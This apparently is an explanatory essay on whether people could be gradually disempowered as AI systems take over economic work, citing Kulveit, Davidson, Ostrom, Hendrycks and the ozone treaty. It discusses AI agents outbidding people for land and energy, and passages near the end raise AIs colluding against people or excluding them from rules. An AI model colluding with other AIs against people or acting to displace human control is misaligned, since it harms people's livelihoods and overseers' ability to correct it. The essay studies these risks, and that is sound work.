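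An economist might answer that reciprocity doesn't require equal partners. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it is relatively good at. But Ricardo's result doesn't guarantee that a person can earn enough to live on. If machines can earn more from the land and energy needed to keep a person alive than that person's work is worth, the person's wage won't cover food. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks did their work more cheaply. But people can own land and vote, which horses couldn't, so the comparison is alarming only if people lose those advantages.

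### When nobody needs the workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose the protection of trade and ownership without any AI seizing power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. Labour earns about 60% of American output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If machines took over all this work, people could still vote and shop, but businesses and governments would have much less reason to keep them satisfied.

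Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay comfortable while their share of economic power shrinks, and a harsher one, in which people can't meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. The harsher outcome could happen because AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop making goods that only people want. Outbidding people for land needs no new technology. American cropland rents for roughly $400 a hectare a year, and solar developers often pay several times that. A farmer who accepts such an offer gains, as does the developer, but people who have no land to rent out lose when they later have to pay more for bread.

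States funded by oil revenue show what may happen when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that answer less to their people. *Position* (2026), which calls for a tax on AI use, goes further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on housing, health care and public jobs. The Gulf states are better evidence for the milder outcome, in which rulers keep citizens comfortable but give them little say.

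Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest reply. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to capital owners, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, the ease of making more AIs might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax away more than half of whatever was left. Davidson also does not see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete themselves into ruin while truthful AI advisers explained what was happening. He guesses that a world where the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone is disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

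Jan Kulveit answered that property and taxes both rest on the state, so relying on them makes everything depend on the state staying friendly. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the King has very little say over the money. A critic pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power through quiet drift. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. That history suggests that holders of formal power notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it, which is roughly what Davidson expects of presidents and chief executives.

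Three papers from 2026 address parts of this dispute but do not settle it. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that choose between human and machine workers. If firms mix the two, the human share can shrink smoothly as AI improves. But if some firms are all human and others all machine, a small improvement can make AI production cheaper and eliminate the human firms at once. Davidson hopes that people could respond to problems as they emerge, which would be much harder in the second case. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an intermediate stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win by being more efficient while their work drifts from what their human members value, people could lose influence before any AI acts alone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in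 AI.

Lawyers offer a more practical proposal in *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers corporations that AI systems would run and people would own. The paper responds to the charge that this would hasten disempowerment by arguing that AI will run much of the economy anyway, and that human owners won't readily let an AI spend a company's assets on its private whims. It says the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment "will be political".

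Davidson considers concentrated ownership much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. A small group of owners would need very little farmland themselves, so they could stop preserving the land that feeds everyone else. They would still need breathable air, and as long as they lived outdoors, preserving it for themselves would preserve it for everyone. That protection would end if they moved into sealed buildings.

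### What it takes to keep a commons

People have managed shared resources without private owners or orders from above. In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Anyone could check a neighbour's hay, and the rule lasted for centuries. Elinor Ostrom compared many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and found eight conditions that the long-lasting ones tended to share. AI agents might establish most of these conditions for their own reasons.

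| Ostrom's condition | Why AI agents might adopt it | What it would mean for people |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | To keep rivals out | It could keep people out as well |
| Rules that suit local conditions | To preserve what they need themselves | The rules would suit machines |
| Users have a say in the rules | To win the cooperation of other agents | Nothing, unless people count as users |
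| Monitoring | Sensors and records make it cheap | Useful if somebody measures what people need |
| Penalties that rise with repeated offences | To deter cheats without expelling them | They enforce whatever the rules happen to be |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | To avoid costly conflict | Useful to people who may bring a case |
| Outside authorities respect the users' rules | To be left alone | It could keep governments from protecting people |
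| Several layers of organisation for a large resource | To run a power grid or a river basin | The atmosphere needs a layer that covers the world |

These conditions describe how a group maintains a resource for its own members. The herders of Törbel looked after the pasture because they depended on it, and the rule gave a stranger no right to graze a cow there. AI agents given the power to make laws have sometimes saved a simulated fishery by agreeing to exclude someone.

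Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AIs band together to restrain any that grab for power. He warns that it would fail if one agent were stronger than all the rest combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the members colluded against people. To prevent collusion, he wants to include people as partners, somewhat as corals house the algae that feed them. But he admits that people would have little to offer in return, so selection would keep pushing against the arrangement.

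### The ozone treaty

The ozone layer is the best example of people protecting a part of the air that nobody owns. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage it. Some customers stopped buying the sprays, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses of the gases kept growing. A producer that gave up CFCs would have lost its customers to competitors and saved very little ozone, and no large producer gave them up until more than a decade after the warning.

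British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, so they stood to lose markets. A fund set up soon afterwards helped poorer countries pay to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had long resisted regulation, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it later sold substitutes. Much of the move away from CFCs came from self-interest, once the treaty had changed what was profitable.

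Monitoring mattered too. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, although countries reported almost no production of it. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040, and over Antarctica around 2066.

Nearly all of Ostrom's conditions were present in some form, and the negotiators all had skin and eyes that ultraviolet light could damage. Machines would have had less reason to support the treaty. Ultraviolet light makes outdoor plastics brittle and fades paint, but their owners might have paid for better coatings and kept making CFCs.

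### Where design begins

Some of the protection in these arguments would arise without anyone designing it. A machine that grows wheat because people pay for it is protecting its income, and it feeds people as a by-product. Machines that respect a farmer's title because their own contracts depend on the same courts would also protect people incidentally. But AI managers will be loyal to human shareholders only if somebody builds that loyalty and keeps testing it, so if Christiano is right, that protection would be the result of design. The ozone treaty was also designed to protect people, along with other living things.

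Trade and property rights can arise among agents that don't care about anyone, but what they protect depends on who has money and property to begin with. Someone would have to deliberately decide to give people a lasting share of a machine economy, or a say in the rules machines make about water and air. Hendrycks makes the related point that steering one AI is not the same as steering the system it belongs to. Even if every firm were well designed, the firms would still need a shared rule to protect the air.

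The two sides also disagree about when to act. Davidson would leave much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and use better AI against it. *Position* argues that its tax should be in force before governments lose their reason to pass it. The ozone negotiators could wait for the evidence because the companies they had to restrain still needed customers, workers and permission to operate. In Critch's story, the firms no longer need any of these by the time people are certain of the danger.
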